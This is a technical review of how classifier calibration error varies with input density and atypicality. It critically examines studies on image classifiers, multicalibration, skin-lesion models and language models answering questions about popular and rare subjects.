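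Density strata are one possible set of regions. If $D$ is the density score, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\mathbb{E}[A \mid C,D])^2\bigr] = \text{calibration loss} + \text{the part of the grouping loss that density explains}$$

The left-hand side is PIECE with squares in place of absolute values. So one can test whether density is a good way to divide a given test set by estimating the explained grouping loss once with density strata and once with the regions of a tree. If the tree explains much more, inputs of equal density have different errors, and the density strata average over them.

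Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one part of feature space and underconfident in another. The trees seemed to separate images by how realistic they were or by type of rendition. The classifiers also showed grouping loss on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted photographs, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet images. Similarly, a language model that assigned topics to questions showed grouping loss on topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but little or none on topics it had trained on.

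The result for ordinary images can be consistent with the density differences that Xiong and colleagues found on ImageNet, because grouping loss squares the errors. Errors of 0.03 on either side of the average give a loss of only 0.0009. The estimate is also a lower bound, and a tree can miss regions with complicated shapes. Still, the result suggests that large opposite errors are less of a concern when the test data resembles the training data than when it includes new kinds of input.

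### Multicalibration

In *Multicalibration*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) start from groups instead of the feature space, and require a model to be calibrated on every group in a specified collection. The collection can be very large and the groups can overlap, so one patient may count as a woman, as a person over 60, and as a woman over 60 with diabetes. The researchers developed this criterion to prevent discrimination against groups that are hidden in an ordinary average.

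*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error as the largest group-weighted ECE of any group. For the top answer, this is

$$\max_{g}\;\sum_v\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{c(x)=v\}\,(v-a)\bigr]\Bigr|$$

The function $g(x)$ is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others, and the sum runs over the confidence values $v$. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes that some work also allows any weight between 0 and 1, so an input can partly belong to a group.

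This covers both approaches to measuring calibration in feature space. With density strata, $g$ is 1 for the inputs in one stratum, and the collection might contain five groups. With local calibration, $g$ is the kernel around one input, and there are as many groups as inputs. Except for where the density cuts are placed, PIECE is the sum of the group-weighted errors over all the density strata, while the multicalibration error is the largest group-weighted error. Xiong and colleagues describe their approach as a specific case of multicalibration that is easier to interpret and implement.

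Weighting by group size protects against noise but makes errors in small groups nearly invisible. In the six-region example, the dense stratum has a group-weighted error of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Adding region B to the collection does not change the result, because its weighted error is 0.075 × 0.05, or about 0.004. Without the weighting, the smallest groups dominate the result. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tried a maximum with no adjustment for noise and found it "completely useless", since it was very large for every model. The paper's preferred measure divides each group's error by its expected noise, which makes a real error in a small group harder to detect.

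Adding groups to the collection requires relatively little extra data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* reviews earlier results in which the number of groups enters the error guarantees only through its logarithm, so going from 5 groups to 1,000 multiplies that factor by about four. Halving the target error requires much more data, about 16 times as much for several of the algorithms.

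Searching for the groups is harder. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues relate the task to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance when the class may contain no perfect rule. Barbera and colleagues consider the search intractable in the feature space of a neural network, where single features, unlike an age column in a table, have no obvious meaning. This seems too pessimistic for small collections of simple groups, since decision trees found useful regions in Perez-Lebel and colleagues' experiments. But no practical search can rule out every pocket of error, so Gopalan and Hu treat the choice of groups as depending on the available data and computing power.

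### Choosing between density and location

The main argument for grouping inputs by density is that it needs less data. Xiong and colleagues note that their method only has to estimate probabilities in two dimensions, confidence and proximity, instead of the full feature space. Detecting the 0.05 gap in region B with 80% probability takes about 780 inputs from that region, which requires a test set of more than 10,000. The evaluator would also have to know where region B is, which isn't necessary when comparing the densest and sparsest fifths of the inputs.

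Density is also often easier to interpret than learned regions. A user can act on the finding that a model is overconfident on inputs unlike the reference data, and every new input has a density score. A region from a decision tree might be "feature 812 above 0.4", which someone has to interpret by looking at examples. Neither approach requires labels for race, hair type or medical history, but where such labels exist and the groups matter, measuring calibration directly in those groups is better. A density split is a poor substitute because a minority group may well lie in a dense region.

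Density strata are the sensible starting point for a question about sparse inputs as a whole, especially with a few thousand test inputs. Location-based measures make more sense when the test set is large, when it mixes several kinds of unusual input, or when someone intends to rely on the apparent good calibration of a sparse stratum. They are also useful for checking a correction. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that measuring a method's success in the same bins used to fit its adjustments evaluates the method on its own target. Reporting only PIECE for a density correction comes close to this.

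One can combine the two by looking for opposite errors only inside the sparse stratum. With 2,000 sparse inputs, an algorithm that groups nearby feature vectors could form four clusters of about 500. At an accuracy of 0.7, the signed gap of each cluster has a standard error of about 0.02, so gaps of more than 0.05 should be visible even after correcting for four tests. Clustering doesn't use the outcomes, so all 2,000 inputs can be used to measure the gaps. A decision tree is more likely to find the regions where the errors differ, but it needs half of the data to find them, which raises the standard error to about 0.03. A map of LCE should show the signed version, with the effective sample size next to it, so that readers can see which parts are based on only a few inputs.

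## What the measurement has shown in image and text classifiers

Most of the evidence that classifiers are more overconfident in sparse regions comes from two 2023 studies. Xiong and colleagues compared dense and sparse inputs of equal confidence in hundreds of image models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how calibration error changes with atypicality in a smaller set of image and text models. The teams share no authors and used different measures of density, so their agreement counts as a partial replication, though both relied heavily on ImageNet.

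### Accuracy at matched confidence in 504 models

Xiong and colleagues computed the bias index for 504 ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public library of trained image models. The index is a model's accuracy on images in dense regions minus its accuracy on images in sparse regions with nearly the same confidence. The difference was significant at the 5% level in more than 400 models (over 80%), compared with about 25 expected by chance. It remained significant in 72% of the models after a Bonferroni correction for 504 tests.

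The test used up to 20,000 matched pairs per model, so even a small difference can be significant. Assuming independent pairs and an accuracy of about 0.8, a difference of 0.8 points is enough for significance, or 1.6 points after the correction. Small differences in confidence within the matched pairs could also produce an index of about a point. The smallest significant differences are therefore doubtful, but the larger ones are hard to explain this way.

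More accurate models tended to have a larger bias index. Among the accurate ones, transformers had a larger index than convolutional networks. Transformers compute the features of each image patch from all the other patches, while convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. Xiong and colleagues name DeiT, XCiT, CaiT and SwinV2 as transformers with a large index, and conclude that transformers are more susceptible to the bias. However, DeiT, CaiT and XCiT come from overlapping groups of researchers and share much of a training recipe, including blended images and softened labels. These techniques tend to lower confidence, so the recipe could matter as much as the architecture.

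The density score may also contribute. Each model sorted the images by its own features, so a model with more informative features may separate unusual images from ordinary ones more cleanly and therefore have a larger index.

The index stayed large after temperature scaling. With two classes, this is guaranteed, because inputs with equal confidence before scaling have equal confidence afterwards and their accuracies don't change. With 1,000 classes, scaling made no noticeable difference to the index, although it could have reduced it. Suppose two images both have a confidence of 0.7, but in one the remaining 0.3 belongs to a single rival class and in the other it is spread evenly over 100 classes. A temperature of 2 lowers the first confidence to 0.60 and the second to 0.13. If sparse images had more widely spread probabilities, one temperature could therefore lower their confidence more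 than that of dense images.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

A model can have a bias index above zero without being underconfident in dense regions, though XCiT's errors did run in opposite directions in dense and sparse regions. Xiong and colleagues' results for other models can be used to check how common this is, because PIECE exceeds ECE only when gaps of opposite sign cancel or when noise adds to the total. The table gives both measures in percentage points, before and after multi-isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits one rising curve from old probabilities to new ones. ECE here uses the same 15 equal-count confidence bins as PIECE. The last column gives the highest noise floor that PIECE could have on a test set of that size, reached if accuracy were 0.5 in every cell.

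| Model and test data | ECE | PIECE | ECE, recalibrated | PIECE, recalibrated | Highest possible floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiT, ImageNet | 3.55 | 4.23 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 3.1 |
| MLP Mixer, ImageNet | 10.93 | 11.02 | 1.22 | 3.39 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8.69 | 8.91 | 0.96 | 1.98 | 3.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 1.18 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 3.1 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet-Sketch | 3.92 | 6.33 | 0.23 | 4.24 | 2.2 |
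| RoBERTa, Yahoo Answers | 4.56 | 4.73 | 0.54 | 2.08 | 2.0 |

Before recalibration, ECE and PIECE nearly agree for MLP Mixer, ResNet-50 and RoBERTa. At any given confidence, these models err in the same direction in dense and sparse regions, so ECE captures nearly all of the error. After recalibration, ECE is close to zero and PIECE is several times larger. For MLP Mixer, PIECE is higher than noise alone could explain, so recalibration removed the average error but left errors in dense and sparse regions that cancel each other out. The PIECE values for BeiT, ResNet-50 and ViT after recalibration are low enough to be mostly noise.

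Parameterized temperature scaling, a more flexible method in which a small network chooses a temperature for each input, made the cancellation worse. On MLP Mixer, ECE and PIECE had been almost equal, but the method lowered ECE to 5.80 and PIECE only to 9.32.

The clearest case is ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 sketches of the ImageNet classes. Xiong and colleagues tested a large vision transformer on it, with recalibration fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After multi-isotonic regression, ECE with the usual equal-width bins was 0.28 and PIECE was 4.24. By ECE, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated on sketches, but its confidence is off by about 4 points in a typical cell.

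The ECE of 0.28 is surprisingly low, because sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 0.8 in every bin an average ECE of about 0.55 on 50,000 images. Temperature scaling, fitted on the same photographs, raised ECE on the sketches from 3.91 to 7.60. An ECE below the noise would be normal for a curve fitted to the sketches themselves, but Xiong and colleagues state that they used photographs. Whatever the reason for the low ECE, the PIECE of 4.24 is still evidence of cancellation, because it is almost twice the highest possible noise floor.

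Of the two text datasets, Yahoo Answers is more informative. After temperature scaling, RoBERTa, a language network fine-tuned here to sort questions into ten topics, had an ECE of 0.46 and a PIECE of 2.22. That PIECE is again above the highest value a perfectly calibrated model could have, which is 2.0 for 60,000 questions. The MultiNLI results are unclear because its two test sets have fewer than 10,000 sentence pairs each. At that size, a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy near 0.87 could have a PIECE of up to 3.3, and the values after temperature scaling were 3.03 and 4.19.

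### Calibration error from typical to atypical inputs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues split test sets into fifths by atypicality and computed ECE in each. The table shows their results for networks trained on balanced classes, using the Gaussian score and ordered from the most typical fifth to the most atypical. The last two columns give the first and last fifths after temperature scaling.

| Network and data | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 1st, scaled | 5th, scaled |
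|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 | 0.009 | 0.073 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
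| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

Calibration error rises with atypicality in every row, with small exceptions among the most typical inputs, but the shape of the rise varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, four fifths of the images have almost no error, and the most atypical fifth contributes 87% of the total. On CIFAR-100, the error is already large in the middle fifth. A user who knew only that atypical inputs have larger errors couldn't tell how atypical an input must be before the model's confidence is unreliable.

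Noise explains little of the increase. For CIFAR, with about 1,000 images per fifth, noise alone would produce an error of at most 0.04, far below the errors in the most atypical fifths. For ImageNet, it would produce even less because the fifths are larger.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' grid groups inputs by both confidence and atypicality, so it holds confidence fixed, unlike these figures. Within the same range of confidence, atypical inputs had lower accuracy and more overconfidence, which is consistent with the bias index.

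After temperature scaling, the most atypical fifth of inputs still has the largest or nearly the largest error in most rows. For ResNet-18, the two CIFAR networks and RoBERTa, scaling increased the error on the most typical fifth. A fitted temperature that was too high for typical inputs and too low for atypical ones would produce this pattern.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group. The fitted temperature rose steadily with atypicality, so the model's confidence had to be lowered more on atypical inputs.

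In both studies, models lean more towards overconfidence on sparse inputs than on dense ones. Whether they are underconfident on dense inputs depends on the model and on any recalibration. Lane's review of calibration metrics summarises Xiong and colleagues' result as overconfidence in sparse areas and underconfidence in dense ones. That describes XCiT well, but not models such as ResNet-50, whose errors hardly cancelled out before recalibration.

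### Confidence falls in sparse regions, but accuracy falls faster

These networks do become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Xiong and colleagues plotted average confidence and accuracy against proximity, and both fell as the data became sparser. Accuracy fell faster, which produced the calibration gap. For example, a model might have a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.93 on images in dense regions, and a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60 on images in sparse ones. The 22-point drop in confidence is a useful warning, but it is too small, because accuracy drops by 33 points.

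Xiong and colleagues suggest overfitting as a cause, meaning that the network learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. They compared accuracy on training and validation images of similar proximity. Accuracy was lower on the validation images by 31.67 points in the sparsest group but by only 0.6 points in the densest. The two sets covered overlapping ranges of proximity, so a difference in sparsity between them doesn't explain the result.

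Part of this striking contrast arises because dense images are easy to classify. If a network gets 98% of dense validation images right, its accuracy there can't be more than 2 points below its training accuracy. Sparse images leave much more room for a drop, whether the cause is memorisation or difficulty generalising from them.

A drop in accuracy causes less overconfidence if confidence drops too. If the network had been well calibrated on the sparse images it trained on, and were just as confident on new ones, it would be overconfident on the new ones by about 32 points. ResNet-50's calibration error in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' most atypical fifth was 7.8 points. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different groups and scores, but it suggests that lower confidence on new images offsets most of the drop in accuracy.

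Overfitting is still a plausible cause of the remaining overconfidence in sparse regions. Researchers could test this by measuring calibration repeatedly while a network trains. If overfitting is responsible, the overconfidence should grow as training accuracy on sparse images exceeds validation accuracy by a wider margin, and it should shrink when researchers add new sparse examples to the training data.

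### What the logistic-regression theorem proves

The theorem of Yuksekgonul and colleagues mentioned earlier concerns logistic regression, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. In their model, the inputs $X$ follow a Gaussian distribution with $d$ independent features of variance 1, and the true probability of class 1 is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \sigma(\beta^{*}\cdot X), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

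The classifier has the correct form and only has to estimate the weights $\beta^{*}$ from $n$ examples. Atypicality is half the squared distance from the centre, $\|X\|^2/2$. The theorem assumes that $n$ is large, $\kappa = d/n$ is small, and $\beta^{*}$ is small, so that the classes overlap heavily. Under these assumptions, the average overconfidence is positive and is higher in more atypical groups.

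The proof rests on a formula for the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) at a given confidence $u$. With $z = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$ and two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is

$$\text{gap}(u) \approx \kappa\,\bigl[c_1\, z\,\sigma'(z) - c_2\,\sigma''(z)\bigr]$$

The factor $\kappa$ shows that the overconfidence comes from estimating many weights with limited data, and it disappears as the training set grows. The terms in the bracket increase as $z$ rises from 0 to 1. The weighted sum grows with the size of the features, so inputs farther from the centre tend to have larger $z$ and, on average, larger gaps.

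This argument gives only limited support to the image results. The proof computes the gap at each confidence from all inputs, then averages those gaps over the confidences found in each group. It therefore shows that atypical inputs more often have confidences at which the classifier is overconfident, but not that the classifier is more overconfident on them than on typical inputs with the same confidence.

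The argument that a larger $z$ gives a larger gap also assumes that $z$ stays between 0 and 1, which corresponds to confidences between 0.5 and 0.73. At a confidence of 0.73, $z\,\sigma'(z)$ is 0.20, but it falls to 0.14 at 0.95 and 0.03 at 0.993, and $-\sigma''(z)$ falls similarly. Image classifiers give many answers with confidence above 0.9. If the formula held there, classifiers would be less overconfident on inputs with more extreme confidences, and the relation with distance could reverse.

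The predicted effect is small as well. With many features, nearly all Gaussian inputs lie at about the same distance from the centre. With 1,000 features, the average distance is about 30.6 in the closest fifth and 32.6 in the farthest. That makes $z$ about 6% larger in the farthest fifth, so an overconfidence of 5.0 points would grow to only about 5.3. ResNet-50's calibration error nearly quadrupled between the two extreme fifths, so something else must explain the size of the effect in neural networks.

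### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, prove that networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, have high confidence far from all their training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and every class score is linear within a region. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + b_k$, where $s_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed.

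If class $t$ has the largest $s_k$, its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq t} e^{-\alpha(s_t-s_j)-(b_t-b_j)}}$$

Every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence approaches 1 unless two classes tie for the largest slope. With two classes, equal constants $b$ and a slope difference of 0.1, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 50$. Temperature scaling can't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the slope difference, so the confidence reaches the same value at twice the $\alpha$.

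This theorem doesn't explain the results on ImageNet. It concerns inputs arbitrarily far away, while real images have pixel values within a fixed range. Its distances are also between inputs, not in the feature space that the density scores use. Within ImageNet, average confidence falls in sparser regions. The theorem also doesn't apply to many transformers, because they rescale their features in a way that isn't piecewise linear. In practice, it is relevant to inputs unlike anything in the test set, such as the output of a faulty sensor. A density-stratified measurement doesn't cover those inputs, and confidence that falls within the test set need not keep falling beyond it.

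### Skin lesions and skin tone

Patients from a minority group may have few similar patients in the training data. Xiong and colleagues motivate their work with a hypothetical patient with dark skin who has a 40% risk of cancer, while a model is 98% confident that the patient does not have cancer. If such patients lie in sparse regions, a correction based on density might help them without anyone recording their skin tone.

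Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 clinical photographs with skin tones graded from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They trained a classifier for nine types of skin condition on top of a fixed network trained on ImageNet, and used a quarter of the photographs for recalibration and a quarter for testing. The recalibration set held 1,950 photographs with tones 1 and 2, 1,509 with tones 3 and 4, 555 with tones 5 and 6, and 131 of unknown tone.

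One study compared ordinary temperature scaling, a separate temperature for each skin-tone group, and its own correction, which combines a temperature that depends on atypicality with an added score for each class. This correction improved accuracy and calibration in every group. Its lowest group accuracy was 0.69, while the highest under the other two methods was 0.63. Its highest group ECE was 0.072, close to the lowest under the other methods, 0.062.

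Density probably wasn't a proxy for skin tone here. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report whether photographs of darker skin were more atypical, which they would have to be for density to act as a proxy. Using a separate temperature for each skin tone should also have helped if the groups had needed very different ones, but the results largely overlapped those with one temperature for everyone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the groups were too small for separate temperatures to help, but 1,950 photographs are plenty for estimating a single number.

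The improvement in accuracy may have little to do with density either. Changing the temperature cannot change which class ranks first, so the improvement depends on the added class scores. Inflammatory conditions make up 10,886 of the 16,577 photographs, or 66%. Always answering "inflammatory" would therefore be more accurate than the other methods (0.63) and nearly as accurate as the new one (0.69). Class scores fitted without atypicality might have produced much of the same gain, but the study did not test this.

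The calibration figures are also uncertain. With 555 photographs, ten bins and an accuracy of about 0.65, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.05 from sampling noise alone. The study is good evidence that the correction helped on average and left no skin-tone group worse off, but weak evidence that measuring density can replace knowing the group.

### What later work adds

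Several later papers repeat the 2023 finding without measuring it again, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Lane restates it in a review. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* assumes that predictions in sparse regions are systematically miscalibrated, but its main experiments report errors by location and over the whole test set, without comparing dense and sparse inputs.

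*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports new measurements of PIECE, comparing Xiong and colleagues' density-based correction, run with their code, with TvA, a general recalibration approach that doesn't use density. TvA had much lower ECE and, for half of the models, also lower PIECE. PIECE includes errors that are the same at every density, so removing those errors lowers it too. The TvA result is therefore consistent with the 504-model result, but a high PIECE alone is poor evidence of a problem with sparse inputs.

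Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss on ImageNet photographs, which limits how large the effect on ordinary images can be and fits a bias index that is widespread but often small. They found a larger loss on artistic renditions, which matches the strong cancellation that Xiong and colleagues found on sketches.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that regions of over- and underconfidence in images and text need not follow dataset labels or any division a person would think of. These regions need not follow density either. The 2023 studies show that density is related to calibration error in many classifiers, but they didn't test whether it predicts that error better than other properties of the input.

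## Language models, numerical predictions and prediction sets

The models discussed so far pick one label from a fixed list. A language model may write a sentence instead, a weather model predicts a temperature, and some methods return several candidate labels at once. One can still compare stated and observed reliability in sparse and dense regions, but the stated reliability is harder to identify, and for language models, so is a typical input.

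### Correct answers and confidence in free text

When a model writes free text, a person or program must judge whether the answer is right, and those judgments can be less accurate in some strata than in others. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and checked whether each recommended item existed in the catalogue. A human annotator found 48.9% of a sample of toys in the catalogue. A common text-matching rule, run over the whole catalogue, gave a figure of 93.8%, because it accepts a short entry as a match for any longer title that contains the same words.

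Ravikumar used another language model as the judge instead. It was wrong on 2% of the films and 22% of the toys. Its mistakes on the toys mostly cancelled out, so the overall rate is usable, but they might not cancel within a stratum of obscure toys. Someone comparing strata should check a sample of the judge's decisions from each stratum by hand.

Studies also measure confidence in different ways. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the average probability of the answer's tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. Suppose a name takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.98, because the rest of the name is easy to predict after the first token. The average is 0.74, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.28. Some of the overconfidence measured this way may therefore come from the averaging. Researchers can instead ask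 the model for a number, but models tend to repeat a few round values. Ravikumar suspects that the models in the recommendation study were rating how good a suggestion was, not how likely it was to exist.

### Typicality without the training data

Most developers don't release the data they train language models on, so evaluators can't measure how close an input is to that data and have to use a substitute measure.

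One substitute is the probability that the model gives to the prompt itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a prompt's atypicality as its negative log-likelihood:

$$a(x) = -\log P(x) = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the prompt. No term in the sum can be negative, so the total grows with length. If tokens contribute 3 on average, a prompt of 50 tokens scores 150 and one of 100 tokens scores 300, even if both are ordinary. Splitting prompts by this score therefore partly splits them by length.

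Dividing a prompt's negative log-likelihood by its number of tokens removes most of the effect of length but introduces a smaller effect in the opposite direction. The first words of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, so short prompts get higher averages. It is better to compute the likelihood of only the part that varies, given the instructions that all the prompts share, and then compare prompts of similar length.

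Even after controlling for length, the likelihood depends on wording as well as content. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give an example of a news article that scores as very typical. It repeats "Delta Air Lines" and "Chapter 11" in its headline and first sentence, which makes the text easier to predict. Their example of an atypical article contains leftover computer codes for apostrophes. A plainly worded question about an unknown footballer could well score as more typical than a misspelled question about a famous one.

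Another option is to measure the distance from a question to its nearest neighbours, using the language model's hidden states (its internal vectors) or the vectors of a separate text encoder. Without the training data, the neighbours have to come from some other collection of questions, so the distance shows how common a question is in that collection. Hidden states may also group questions by form, so "Where was this player born?" may have many close neighbours whether the player has thousands of pages in the training data or a single line.

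Evaluators can group questions about people, places and works by popularity, using measures such as page views on Wikipedia or the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject. These measures are easy to obtain and do not depend on the model, but they reflect public attention, which can change after training. Evaluators also have to choose whether to measure the popularity of the question's subject, the correct answer or the model's answer. Grouping questions by the popularity of the correct answer has the same flaw as grouping images by true class.

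Counts in a text collection come closest to training frequency. If the developer has published the training data, one can count the documents that mention the subject, or those that mention both the subject and the answer. Ni and colleagues cannot see the training data, so they count joint mentions in Wikipedia instead. Such counts miss alternative spellings, combine people who share a name, and include pages that mention both the subject and the answer without stating the fact that connects them. They can also be too small to be useful. For basketball players and their birthplaces, the median count was 3 when ChatGPT answered correctly and 1 when it did not.

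### Alpaca-7B in 2023

Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the prompt-likelihood score to Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023. The model classified news articles by topic (AG News), film reviews by sentiment (IMDB), and questions by the type of answer they need (TREC). The table shows the results for each quarter of each test set, ordered from the most typical prompts to the least typical.

| Dataset | Measure | 1st quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
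|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | ECE | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| AG News | Accuracy | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.580 |
| IMDB | ECE | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| TREC | ECE | 0.139 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.207 |
| TREC | Accuracy | 0.744 | 0.680 | 0.592 | 0.544 |

Accuracy falls steadily from the most typical quarter of the data to the least typical on all three datasets, but expected calibration error (ECE) rises steadily only on IMDB. On AG News, the most typical quarter has a larger ECE than the two middle ones. The TREC figures are too noisy to rank the quarters. TREC's four accuracies are all multiples of 0.008, which suggests 125 questions per quarter. With that few questions and ten confidence bins, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.11.

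Review length may explain part of the IMDB result. The reviews vary a lot in length, up to the model's limit of 512 tokens, and a long review that praises the acting but criticises the plot is harder to classify than a short one. The experiment is more of historical interest than a guide to current models, but it is easy to repeat on any model whose token probabilities are available.

### Popular answers that are wrong

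Later studies mostly use popularity. Ni and colleagues asked six language models for the directors of 10,964 films and the performers of 2,157 songs. They also asked three of the models for the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The six included ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models' average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765.

Models were more confident in wrong answers about films and songs when Wikipedia often mentioned those answers together with the subject of the question. For example, a model may name a film's producer as its director. With the other popularity measures held fixed, the rank correlation between confidence and joint mentions ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. For birthplaces, it was close to zero.

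Ni and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones, but their data are mixed. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the city it named had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the correct city. When it got a director wrong, the pattern reversed, with a median of 5 for the director it named and 21 for the correct one.

The most useful test for a stratified analysis is whether popularity predicts correctness among answers with the same confidence. Ni and colleagues trained one small network to predict whether an answer is right from its confidence alone, and another from its confidence and the number of joint mentions. On data with the natural mix of right and wrong answers, both were fairly well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.031 and 0.041 respectively. But adding joint mentions lowered the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities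 from 0.103 to 0.081.

Calibration error accounts for so little of either figure that most of the 0.022 difference must be grouping loss, the variation in accuracy among answers with the same confidence. The square root of 0.022 is about 0.15, so two sets of answers with the same confidence but different numbers of joint mentions could have accuracies about 15 points above and below their average, and ECE would not show it.

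This is strong evidence that joint mentions carry information that confidence lacks, but weaker evidence about sparse regions. A count of zero may mean that the film is obscure, or that the film is famous and the answer is wrong. In the second case, the count serves as a check of the answer against Wikipedia rather than a measure of how unusual the question is. The popularity of the question's subject is closer to a measure of how typical an input is, and it helped much less. On data with a more even mix of right and wrong answers, decisions about whether to accept an answer were right 77.1% of the time when based on confidence alone. Adding the subject's popularity raised this to 77.9%, while adding joint mentions raised it to 82.6%.

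### When a test creates the pattern

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, report what looks like the reverse of the usual result. They gave 22 open models four-option multiple-choice questions and grouped the answers by the popularity of the chosen option. Average confidence was between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, but accuracy fell from 0.45 for unpopular choices to 0.03 for popular ones.

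Much of this drop comes from the test's design. In several versions, the wrong options were deliberately made more popular than the correct one. Correct answers were also rarely popular in the source data. In MuSiQue, one of the four source datasets, only 4.2% of them scored above 0.7 on a popularity scale from 0 to 1. If every question has one wrong option above 0.7 and a model picks at random, only 0.042/1.042, or about 4%, of the popular options it picks will be correct. A test with mostly popular correct answers would show the opposite pattern.

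Comparing versions of the same questions is more informative. When all the wrong options were made more popular than the correct one, accuracy on the MuSiQue questions rose slightly for Llama-3-8B, from 44.9% to 45.5%, and for Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.0% to 42.0%. Accuracy fell for larger commercial models, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 874 questions. Some models do seem more likely to choose wrong answers that are popular, but the effect is far smaller than a fall from 0.45 to 0.03 suggests.

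### Rare diseases and training frequency

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested language models on 2,000 patient records, each a list of clinical findings with a confirmed diagnosis. The disease was ultra-rare in 939 of them, meaning that it affects fewer than about one person in 100,000. Eight small open models put the correct disease first in at most 4.6% of these cases. Seven of the eight did so in between 33% and 41% of cases with less rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues report that the models' stated confidence stayed far too high on the ultra-rare cases.

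A few well-known diseases account for much of this contrast. In the full collection, one genetic disorder, neurofibromatosis type 1, makes up 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases. If every disease counts equally, accuracy on the less rare cases falls from about 40% to about 10%, and the ratio between the two groups' accuracies falls from 9–25 to 2–6, depending on the model. A few popular subjects can dominate a stratum in any split by popularity, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole diseases or subjects, not single questions.

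A disease's prevalence among patients also differs from how often it appears in training data. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing ultra-rare and less rare diseases with similar numbers of case reports in their collection. The accuracy gap remained about as large, but they found only 13 such pairs, and case reports are a rough proxy for training data.

Ultra-rare diseases could also be harder to diagnose from the findings given. A simple program that compares findings with published disease profiles was right on 31.4% of the less rare cases and 25.6% of the ultra-rare ones, which suggests the findings are nearly as informative for the ultra-rare cases. However, some of the profiles and patient records come from the same sources, and under a stricter control for this overlap, the program's accuracy on ultra-rare cases could be as low as 5.2%.

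### Accuracy, calibration and willingness to abstain

A perfectly calibrated model would still be of no use to a doctor if it were right on only 4% of ultra-rare cases. An evaluation should therefore give separate figures for accuracy, calibration and how often the model declines to answer in each stratum.

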